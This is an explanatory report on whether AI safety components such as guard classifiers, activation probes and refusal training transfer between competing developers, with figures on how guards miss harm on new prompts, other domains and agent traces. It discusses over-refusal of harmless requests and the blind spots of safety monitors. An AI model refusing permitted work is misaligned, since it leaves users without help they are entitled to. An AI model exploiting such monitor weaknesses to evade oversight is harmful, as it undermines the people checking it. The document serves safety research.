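# Can alignment and safety components be shared across competing AI developers?

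## What can be shared, and what counts as working elsewhere

Companies that train large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, also build the parts that keep those models from helping with serious harm. A safety component is any of these parts that another company could adopt separately, such as a classifier that screens messages, a set of test prompts or a written policy. Some developers publish theirs, and rivals are free to use them. Whether a published component still works on a rival's model has to be tested, and the answer varies by type of component. A component that works everywhere could spare developers the work of rebuilding the same protection, but it could also leave them all with the same flaw.

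### How developers make and release models

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of small connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines weights as the strengths of those connections. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning follows and uses far less data, which the developer selects to shape how the model answers people. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture, training data and recipe, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma.

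Much safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. Over-refusal is the error of refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A typical example is refusing to help a student with nuclear engineering homework. A model can also answer a request in part. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a training approach called safe-completions, which focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on classifying the user's intent as good or bad. A model trained this way can discuss a biology question in general terms and leave out the operational detail.

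Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This can make it harder to say which model family the student belongs to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into students built on Qwen and Llama, so each student derives from two companies' work.

Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download and run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot recall such a model, and users can strip its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. The download includes whatever the developer trained into the weights, but a downloaded model has a classifier around it only if the person running it installs one.

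### One harmful request on its way through a deployed system

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen. A guard classifier, a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe, first checks the message. If the classifier labels it unsafe, the system can return a fixed refusal. If the message gets through, the chatbot's fine-tuning should lead it to refuse. If it answers anyway, another classifier checks the answer together with the question and can block it. The developer logs the exchange and later audits the logs for patterns that no single message would reveal. Developers layer these checks, a practice called defence-in-depth, because each one sometimes fails.

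Working systems are more complicated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that monitor the internal signals of the family's two larger models, Sol and Terra, as they write. When those signals look suspicious, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to continue. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity content and passes what it flags to a slower "safety reasoner", which compares the answer with a written taxonomy of threats and blocks the worst answers. Accounts that repeatedly trigger these monitors get a closer review, sometimes by a person, and may lose access. On deliberately difficult test cases, the monitors caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

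Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes much the same arrangement. The company sets rules in a usage policy, trains its model, Claude, to follow them, and uses classifiers, which are also versions of Claude, to monitor conversations in real time. Afterwards it summarises individual interactions and searches the summaries for misuse that shows only in aggregate. Since two competitors have converged on such similar sequences of checks, it is at least plausible that a part built for one developer's system would fit into the other's.

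### What each component needs from the host model

The host model is the one that a component protects, tests or changes. Components differ sharply in how much access to it they require.

| Component | Place on the path | Access to the host model |
|---|---|---|
| Guard classifier | Before and after the model | The text going in and coming out |
| Red-team dataset (prompts written to provoke harm) | Testing, usually before release | The ability to send prompts and read answers |
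| Auditing tool | Testing, or review of logs | Conversations with the model, or records of them |
| Refusal training data | Inside the model, through fine-tuning | The right and the means to change its weights |
| Probe | Inside the model, while it runs | Its internal activations |

A guard and the model it protects need to share only text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, to protect the larger Claude Opus 4. Nothing in that arrangement requires the two models to come from the same company. Using refusal training data, which pairs harmful requests with safe answers, also requires the ability to train the protected model. The owner of a closed model can train it on a rival's published pairs, but outsiders need the owner's permission. If the model's weights are open, anyone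 can do it.

Probes reach deepest into the model. They are small classifiers trained on its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at every layer for each token (a word or fragment of a word). In the simplest version, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe multiplies each token's activations by a learned list of weights *w*, adds up the products, averages over all the tokens, and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. The Google DeepMind team estimated that its best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same traffic, and Google now runs such probes on Gemini to detect attempts to use it for cyberattacks.

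However, *w* is meaningful only in the host model's coordinates. Another model's activation lists may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the numbers represent different things. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared probes trained separately on Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4. Each probe worked very well on its own model, but the cosine similarity between any two probes' weight lists was below 0.02, roughly what two random lists of that length would give. OpenAI accordingly trains and tunes new activation classifiers for each model.

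### Three tests of transfer

A component transfers if it keeps its effect on another model family without unacceptable side effects. The three tests are whether it runs there, whether it stays accurate, and whether it damages anything else.

For components that handle only text, running with another developer's model is the easy part. Ordinary probes fail to run, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes a method that makes them portable. Every model processes the same few hundred example texts, called anchors. Each new text is then described by the angles between its activations and those of each anchor in the same model. For text activations *u* and anchor activations *v*, the angle is arccos(*u*·*v* / |*u*||*v*|). With 300 anchors, every model produces a list of 300 angles in the same order, whatever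 the size of its activations. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore run on another's without labelled examples from the new model.

The accuracy a probe loses when moved to another model varies by task and dataset. Bakker and Louizos measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, their probes for unsafe answers scored 94.9 on the model they were trained on and 86.4 after being moved to another. On Toxic-chat prompts, scores fell less, from 87.5 to 83.6. Probes that predicted the right answer to general-knowledge questions lost almost nothing on one question set and about 16 points on another. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same probe will work on the next.

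Transferring probes within a model lineage looks safer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied ordinary probes trained on base models to their instruction-tuned and DeepSeek-distilled descendants and found similar accuracy, although the alarm threshold had to be reset for each new dataset. The probes were trained on only 450 prompts, and every base model was a Qwen2.5 or a Llama 3.1, so the result may not hold for other lineages.

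Guards can also lose accuracy because the answers they judge vary with the model that wrote them. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran open guards on answers from ten models. They scored the guards by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that are flagged. A guard called MD-Judge scored 92.6 on answers from Zephyr and 55.6 on answers from Llama 2. Some of that gap may have little to do with the guard, since F1 tends to drop when harmful answers are rare and Llama 2 was comparatively cautious. Still, a single overall score can hide large differences in a guard's results from one model to another.

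Developers can most easily neglect to test whether a guard damages the model's other behaviour, because a guard that blocks everything would score perfectly on safety. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages and cultures, compared several ways of attaching a guard to a model. Blocking messages at the input, the most common method, made responses safer but significantly reduced the share of requests that got a real answer. Rates of over-refusal and unsafe responses can also change independently. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 avoided over-refusal on 69.6% of harmless requests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 98.9%, while the share of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 96.1% to 94.3%.

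This test should also include computing cost. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% and also lowered the computing cost. The harm a guard does is mostly visible, in the form of added expense, delay and wrongly blocked messages. Refusal training, by contrast, changes the host model's weights, so its side effects can appear in reasoning or general helpfulness, where safety testers are unlikely to look.

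### Artefacts, methods, policies and warnings

Companies sometimes share a finished artefact, such as a dataset or a classifier's weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a classifier whose weights anyone may use and modify under its licence. The adopter writes the policy that the classifier applies. Because the policy is separate from the classifier, a developer could also publish its written policy for others to use with their own classifiers.

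A developer that adopts a shared method still has to build its own version. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which caught 94.8% of the concerning examples in a preliminary test on synthetic prompts and raised no false alarms. Anthropic committed to sharing its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a "blueprint" that other developers could follow in partnership with the same agency. A rival that did so would have a different classifier, so Anthropic's test results would not apply to it.

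Companies can also warn each other about jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating them. A warning is useful to a rival only if the rival's model has the same weakness.

### The saving and the common flaw

One reason to share safety components is that rebuilding them is difficult. A conventional classifier needs thousands of hand-picked examples of safe and unsafe text, as OpenAI points out, and must be retrained when the policy changes. Probes need retraining whenever the host model changes, and *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) lists reasons why that may be impossible: the company may have deleted the original examples, privacy rules may restrict their use, or an outside vendor may own them. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic,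 is a precedent for competitors relying on common protection.

The case against rests on how failures combine. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out the arithmetic for two safeguards that face the same prompt. If one misses a fraction *p*₁ of attacks and the other *p*₂, the fraction that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Let each miss one attack in ten. If the failures are unrelated (ρ = 0), both miss 1% of attacks. At ρ = 0.5 the figure is 5.5%, and at ρ = 1 it is the full 10%, so the extra safeguard adds nothing. The formula describes two layers in one system, but it applies just as well to guards at two companies and the chance that one prompt defeats both. If the companies run identical copies of one guard with identical settings, ρ for that layer is 1. Researchers call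 reliance on the same or closely related systems a monoculture.

Choosing safeguards that merely look different may not help much. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, built on several distinct mechanisms, around one open-weight model. They let the attacker adapt to each safeguard and recorded which harmful requests got through. Two runs of the same attack on the model without safeguards succeeded on similar sets of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards failed on measurably more similar sets than that. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get past any defence. Developers do try to make their layers less likely to fail together. OpenAI, for example, trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. A company that adopted a rival's guard could keep that separation within its own system, but its guard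 would fail on the same prompts as the rival's.

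## Llama Guard and other open classifiers with fixed categories

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and most open guard classifiers since then have followed its design. Competing developers can run these classifiers on their own chatbots, but the text may then differ from the training data in several ways: responses from another model family, unfamiliar user prompts, new subjects, or records of a software agent's actions instead of a chat. Researchers have tested each of these changes, mostly in separate studies, and the resulting performance drops vary widely.

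### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model made by fine-tuning the smallest version of Llama 2 to classify messages as safe or unsafe. Its input contains an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's answer, a numbered list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. After "unsafe" it adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. The six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.

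The first token also supplies a confidence score. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a raw score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. For a guard only two of these matter, and the probability of "unsafe" is

*p*(unsafe) = exp(*z*ᵤ) / (exp(*z*ᵤ) + exp(*z*ₛ)),

where *z*ᵤ is the raw score for "unsafe" and *z*ₛ the one for "safe". Raw scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.88. Whoever runs the guard chooses the probability at which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more harmful text and also blocks more harmless text.

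Meta built Llama Guard with a small set of 13,997 labelled prompts and answers, and held back a quarter of them for testing. The prompts came from a dataset that Anthropic had published, so Llama Guard depended on a rival's safety component. Internal Llama models wrote the answers, and Meta's own red team labelled everything. The categories were uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and only 89 under self-harm.

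Llama Guard's categories are part of its input, so a user can replace them. Inan and colleagues tested this on a dataset that OpenAI had built around its own moderation rules. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes a classifier's accuracy across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the input also contained a few examples of each OpenAI category. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.856. That is a good result for a guard working under another company's rules, although Llama Guard had scored 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts. It scored only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, partly because harmful messages are rare there, which lowers this measure for any classifier. In practice, most guards of this kind use the categories they were trained on,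 but OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes whatever policy the adopter writes.

### Successors from 2024 to 2026

Other developers kept Llama Guard's design and changed the base model, the data and the categories. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists the training data of many of the resulting classifiers. The table adds Alibaba's figure for Qwen3Guard to that list.

| Guard | Built on | Year | Training examples |
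|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 | 2023 | 13,997 |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | 2024 | 10,500 |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B | 2024 | 86,759 |
| NemotronGuard | Llama 3.1 | 2025 | 514,617 |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | 2025 | over 1.19 million |
| Octopus | Qwen2.5 | 2026 | 200,000 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Qwen3 | 2026 | 2.8 million |

Meta has released three more generations of Llama Guard, each built on a newer Llama model. Google's ShieldGemma covers four kinds of harm and checks one policy at a time. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, also labels whether an answer is a refusal. IBM's Granite Guardian has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The classifiers' category lists differ so much that *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) does not score them against each other, and most comparisons use only the safe-or-unsafe verdict.

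Alibaba's Qwen team describes a partial remedy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow and others would not. The team trained a strict model and a loose model on half of the data, ran both on the other half, and labeled the examples they disagreed on as controversial. An adopter can treat that label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). A separate version checks a chatbot's answer token by token as the chatbot writes it.

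Many of these guards are already built on another company's model. NVIDIA built NemotronGuard on Meta's Llama, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes guards built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The paper treats any single guard as a single point of failure, so its smallest model filters quickly and passes doubtful cases to a larger one.

### Answers from another model family

The change most specific to sharing a guard between developers is that it must judge answers from a different model. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve public benchmarks, and MD-Judge was not the only one whose scores varied with which of ten models wrote the answers. Llama Guard 3's F1 on answers to jailbreak prompts ranged from 60.0 for Llama 2 to 91.2 for a model called Starling. This large gap may not be a failure to transfer between developers, because Meta made both Llama Guard 3 and Llama 2, the model on which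 it scored lowest.

F1 falls when harmful answers are rare, and its formula shows by how much. Let TP be the number of harmful answers that the guard flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of harmless answers it flags by mistake. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

usually multiplied by 100. Imagine a guard that always catches 80% of harmful answers and always flags 10% of harmless ones. A careless model gives 30 harmful and 10 harmless answers. The guard flags 24 of the harmful ones and one harmless one, for an F1 of 87. A cautious model gives 10 harmful and 60 harmless answers. Now the guard flags 8 harmful and 6 harmless ones, and its F1 is 67. The guard has not become any worse, but its score has dropped by 20 points.

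The samples were small, from 33 answers for Zephyr to 69 for Llama 2. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of each model's answers were harmful, but their F1 scores narrow the possibilities because F1 is calculated from whole-number counts. For Starling's 37 answers, an F1 of 91.2 requires either 26 correct flags and 5 errors or 31 correct flags and 6 errors, so at least 26 of the answers were harmful. For Llama 2, all nine guards' scores are consistent with as few as six harmful answers among the 69. Eight of the nine guards also scored lowest on Llama 2's answers, which suggests that the low scores are due more to the sample than to any one guard.

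Another experiment in the same study suggests how a cautious model could also cause real errors. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe questions and replaced every answer with a blank space. Although a blank answer cannot be harmful, Llama Guard 3 gave it an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe question and only 16.4% after an unsafe one. Its scores therefore depended partly on the question. If the same is true when it scores refusals, it will raise false alarms on any model that refuses often.

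Training on answers from several models may help a classifier perform consistently across models. WildGuard, which was trained this way, scored between 80.0 and 94.5 on the ten models. One of NVIDIA's Aegis guards, trained only on answers from Mistral, scored between 31.2 and 89.3. Two HarmBench classifiers also did well, but their scores are weaker evidence because the test answers came from data HarmBench had used to validate its classifiers during development.

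*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measures how often a guard's verdict on an answer flips when retrieved documents are added to the guard's input, a comparison that does not depend on how many answers were harmful. Eight models answered the same 6,795 harmful queries with retrieved documents attached, and each guard judged every answer with and without those documents. The flip rate varied widely with the model that wrote the answer, so that model does seem to matter, but no model family is hard for every guard. Answers from Google's gemma-7b-it produced the fewest flips for Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B acting as a guard.

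### Whether the confidence score can be trusted

A developer might accept some wrong verdicts if the guard were at least unsure about them, since it could send the doubtful cases to a person. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether that would work. The evaluator sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

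ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of verdicts in bin *m* and *N* the total. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 80 of them and gets 60 right, which is 75%, so the gap is 20 points. It is 60% confident in the other 20 and gets 14 right, a gap of 10 points. The ECE is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 points.

Every guard that Liu and colleagues tested had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10, which researchers commonly treat as poor. The lowest averages were WildGuard's 14.4 on prompts and MD-Judge's 11.4 on answers. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1 on prompts and 24.0 on answers. The guards were usually overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. Even a guard with a high F1 score could be poorly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 and an ECE of 34.9.

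Llama Guard 3's ECE also varied with the answering model, from 17.1 on Qwen's answers to 36.5 on Koala's. These figures are uncertain, because a few dozen answers spread over 15 bins can produce wide gaps by chance. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides the raw scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples. It lowered Llama Guard 3's average ECE on answers only from 24.0 to 22.0. An adopter would do better to set a threshold using its own traffic than to trust the number that comes with the guard.

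### Prompts outside the public benchmarks

Guard developers train and test on many of the same public collections, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the test prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that it generalised best.

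The two sets also differ in how many harmless prompts they contain, with about 500 in the public set and only 10 in the new one. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much better on the public set, even if it detects nothing harmful. To correct roughly for this, the last two columns below use Young's totals for each guard to estimate the share of harmful prompts it caught. The estimates are given as ranges because Young doesn't report a separate score for the 10 harmless new prompts.

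| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The collapses of Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain after the correction. Llama Guard 3's apparent loss of 26 points almost disappears, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Granite Guardian's steadiness is less impressive because it had little accuracy to lose. It missed about half of the harmful prompts in each set and passed only 65.7% of the harmless ones.

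The reason the strong guards fell is less clear. Young suspects that their training data included public test prompts, but concedes that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts were also less openly harmful than the public ones, and Young wrote them expecting guards to miss them. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. That is far too small to explain a fall of 57 points, but large enough to make the ranking of the weaker guards uncertain.

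NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, both derived from general-purpose chat models, wrote a chatbot's reply instead of a verdict in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases, respectively. Some of these replies contained harmful content. Changing only the wording of the instruction moved ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy between 48.6% and 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. A company that rewrites the instruction to suit its own system should therefore test the guard again.

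### A different subject, with different rules

Banks and social networks worry about different harms. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 real safety policies from eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. They extracted over 1,000 rules from these policies and used language models to write more than 100,000 examples. Each unsafe example had a safe counterpart on the same topic. The share of harmful text is therefore roughly the same in every domain, which makes F1 scores easier to compare across domains than across Liu and colleagues' ten models.

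In a test of 19 guards, most had clear strengths and weaknesses. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 81.6 on cybersecurity but 13.8 on code generation, although the two fields may seem related. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, scored 83.5 on cybersecurity but only 5.3 on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. The 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian did best in finance (90.4) and scored above 60 in every field. ShieldGemma 9B scored 1.9 in finance. Most guards erred towards letting text through. On social media, average precision (the share of flagged text that was harmful) was 70%, while average recall (the share of harmful text that was flagged) was 48%.

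Newer versions of Llama Guard were broader but not better in every category. On 23 categories from Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 29 in the first version to 61 in the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 5 to 69. But F1 on hate speech fell from 78 in the third version to 73 in the fourth. An adopter that upgrades may lose accuracy on the category it cares about.

Kang and colleagues also report that smaller guards sometimes beat larger ones. Their example is Llama Guard 3, whose 1-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 48.5, against 42.3 for the 8-billion one. But the smaller model's result may reflect chance, since it scored between 46 and 52 in every domain and a coin toss gives an F1 of 50 on a balanced test.

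Part of the loss in performance in a new domain comes from new rules. Qwen3Guard's two modes, which differ only in how they count controversial cases, give an idea of how much a change in rules can affect scores. On one of NVIDIA's Aegis test sets, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Alibaba's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each test. With either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of the best rival in the same comparison.

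Differences in rules cannot account for everything. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 32,460 samples that people had labelled under a single scheme of 15 unsafe categories. They concluded that different threats need different decision boundaries, which one model struggles to learn together. Their alternative sends each input to a specialised guard, and detected specific threats better than strong general guards. A shared guard built this way would be a collection of specialised guards, and each adopter could add one for its own field.

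### From conversations to agent traces

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading files or sending email. Its trace is the record of those steps. A guard can classify a trace because it is text, but a harmful action may look innocent in that text. For example, deleting a file can be routine or disastrous depending on what the user asked for ten steps earlier.

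The software company ServiceNow ran the same guards on public chat benchmarks and on its own set of agent workflows while developing *AprielGuard* (2025). False alarms in the table are the share of safe items that a guard flagged.

| Guard | Harmful caught, chat | Harmful caught, agents | False alarms, chat | False alarms, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 52% | 3% | 7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68% | 23% | 5% | 5% |
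| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94% | 25% | 18% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 90% | 28% | 15% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 86% | 86% | 13% | 83% |

Granite Guardian 3.2 5B kept catching harmful workflows, but only by flagging nearly everything, as the last column shows. ServiceNow's own guard caught 77% of harmful workflows with 2% false alarms, but it had an advantage over the rest because the company had trained it on synthetic agent workflows and also wrote the test.

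Independent tests have produced similar results. *ASEval* (2026) used two guard models to monitor agents running on Qwen3.5-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen3Guard 8B detected between 3.3% and 17.8% of harmful runs, and Llama Guard 3 detected between 2.7% and 5.6%. Detection did not always prevent harm, because a guard could flag a run after the harmful action.

Input length is one obstacle. ShieldGemma accepts only 8,192 tokens, so *AgentDoG* (2026) had to cut traces into single turns to evaluate it, which hides any harm that builds up over several steps. Guards built for agents also transfer poorly between agent-monitoring tasks, so length cannot be the whole problem. In *StepGuard* (2026), a guard trained on whole traces was better than its base model at judging whole traces but worse at judging individual steps.

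Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *UNIGUARD*. On ATBench, a benchmark of long agent traces, they measured an F1 of 7.3 for Llama Guard 3 and 9.8 for the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which scored between 66 and 86 on chat benchmarks. The Qwen3Guard model's confidence was also poorly calibrated on the traces, with an expected calibration error of 49, compared with less than 10 on every chat test. A guard specialized for written policies scored 87.6 on a test of that task and 7.1 on ATBench.

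To address this, they trained the guard on the same cases in several formats. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and rendered each as a prompt, an answer, a longer conversation, a single agent's trace and a trace of several agents working together. They fine-tuned the small Qwen3Guard on these with three objectives. The first rewarded correct labels, and the second pulled the model's internal representations of the same case closer together across formats. The third compared the guard's confidence on one version of a case with how reliably it labelled the other versions, and penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence.

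The resulting guard, UniGuard, scored 66.4 on ATBench, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.2. Its ECE on ATBench was 7.9, and its F1 on the original chat tests fell by only 0.35 points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without the second and third objectives, had already raised the ATBench score from 9.8 to 46.7. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from a lack of training on the format, which is fairly easy to fix. It is less certain how well the fix works on real agents, because the training traces were synthetic and Pham and colleagues make no claim about new tools or new kinds of harm.

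### Which change costs most

On this evidence, a new interface hurts guard performance the most. Nearly every chat guard lost most of its ability to detect harm in agent traces, and those that kept it also flagged most of the safe traces. New prompts have the second-largest effect, cutting detection by half or more for the strongest guards, although that result comes from 145 prompts by one author. The two drops are close for Qwen3Guard 8B, whose catch rate fell from about 90% to a third on new prompts and from 94% to a quarter on agent workflows.

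Moving to a new domain can weaken a badly chosen guard just as much. Llama Guard 3 caught 70% of harmful text in cybersecurity but under 8% in code generation. The small Granite Guardian caught at least 54% in every domain, so a developer can avoid much of this loss by comparing guards on its own subject before adopting one.

Of the four changes, moving a guard to another model family has the weakest evidence against it. The widest gaps come from samples of a few dozen answers, and a difference in how often the models misbehaved could explain much of them. This change is also the only one specific to using another developer's guard. Meta would face the other three if it put Llama Guard around its own agents.

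## gpt-oss-safeguard, a shared classifier that reads the adopter's own policy

A guard with fixed categories applies its maker's view of what is harmful, so a company that adopts the guard also adopts that view. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a guard from the French developer Mistral, gives the example of text that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental health platform. Most guards would label the text the same way in both places. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 to share a classifier while letting each adopter decide what counts as harmful. It is a policy-reading guard, meaning that the adopter supplies written rules whenever the guard runs. However, outside tests suggest that guards of this kind often fail to apply complicated rules.

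### From written rules to a label

The adopter gives gpt-oss-safeguard both a policy and the content to judge, which can be a user's message, a chatbot's answer or a whole conversation. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and then gives a label. A conventional classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, if a label is wrong, the adopter can read the reasoning, reword the policy and try again without retraining. The policy need not concern safety in the usual sense. For example, OpenAI suggests that a video game forum could write one for posts about cheating.

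The approach comes from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the labels it gave content under a policy matched the judgement of human experts. The public version is fine-tuned from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and comes in two sizes. According to OpenAI's model card for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them at a time, and fits on a single NVIDIA H100 data-centre chip. The smaller model has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion at a time. Both handle only text, and their Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use.

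Reasoning takes time and computing power. Llama Guard gives its verdict in its first token, whereas a reasoning guard may write hundreds of tokens first. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing. To limit this, OpenAI uses the reasoning model only on content that fast classifiers flag, as with GPT-5.6. It also sometimes runs the review in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait and the system can still intervene. A busy platform that adopted gpt-oss-safeguard would probably need similar arrangements, but OpenAI's release does not include the fast classifiers.

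### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results on an internal test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy.

| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
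| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The extra training clearly helped, since both guards beat the models they came from by more than 11 points. The larger guard leads GPT-5 by only three points, and OpenAI gives no margin of error. The model that OpenAI kept for itself scored highest. gpt-oss-safeguard is a separate and somewhat weaker version of a core component of OpenAI's safety stack, although ROOST, the non-profit that helped with the release, calls it a core component in its announcement, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*.

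A score below 50% is better than it looks, because an item counts as correct only if the guard judges every policy correctly. If each item came with five policies, a guard that judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not report how many policies it used. The models scored much closer together on two public datasets. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, against 82.8 for Safety Reasoner. On ToxicChat they scored 79.3 and 79.9, slightly below GPT-5's 81.0.

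All these tests used OpenAI's own policies or a short prompt adapted from them. They measure how well the guard applies OpenAI's rules, so they are of limited use to an adopter with different rules.

OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for complex risks. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard where a harm is new or changing, where examples are scarce, or where a well-explained label matters more than speed. A small company with no labelled data therefore has more to gain from the model than a large developer that already has a trained classifier for the same risk.

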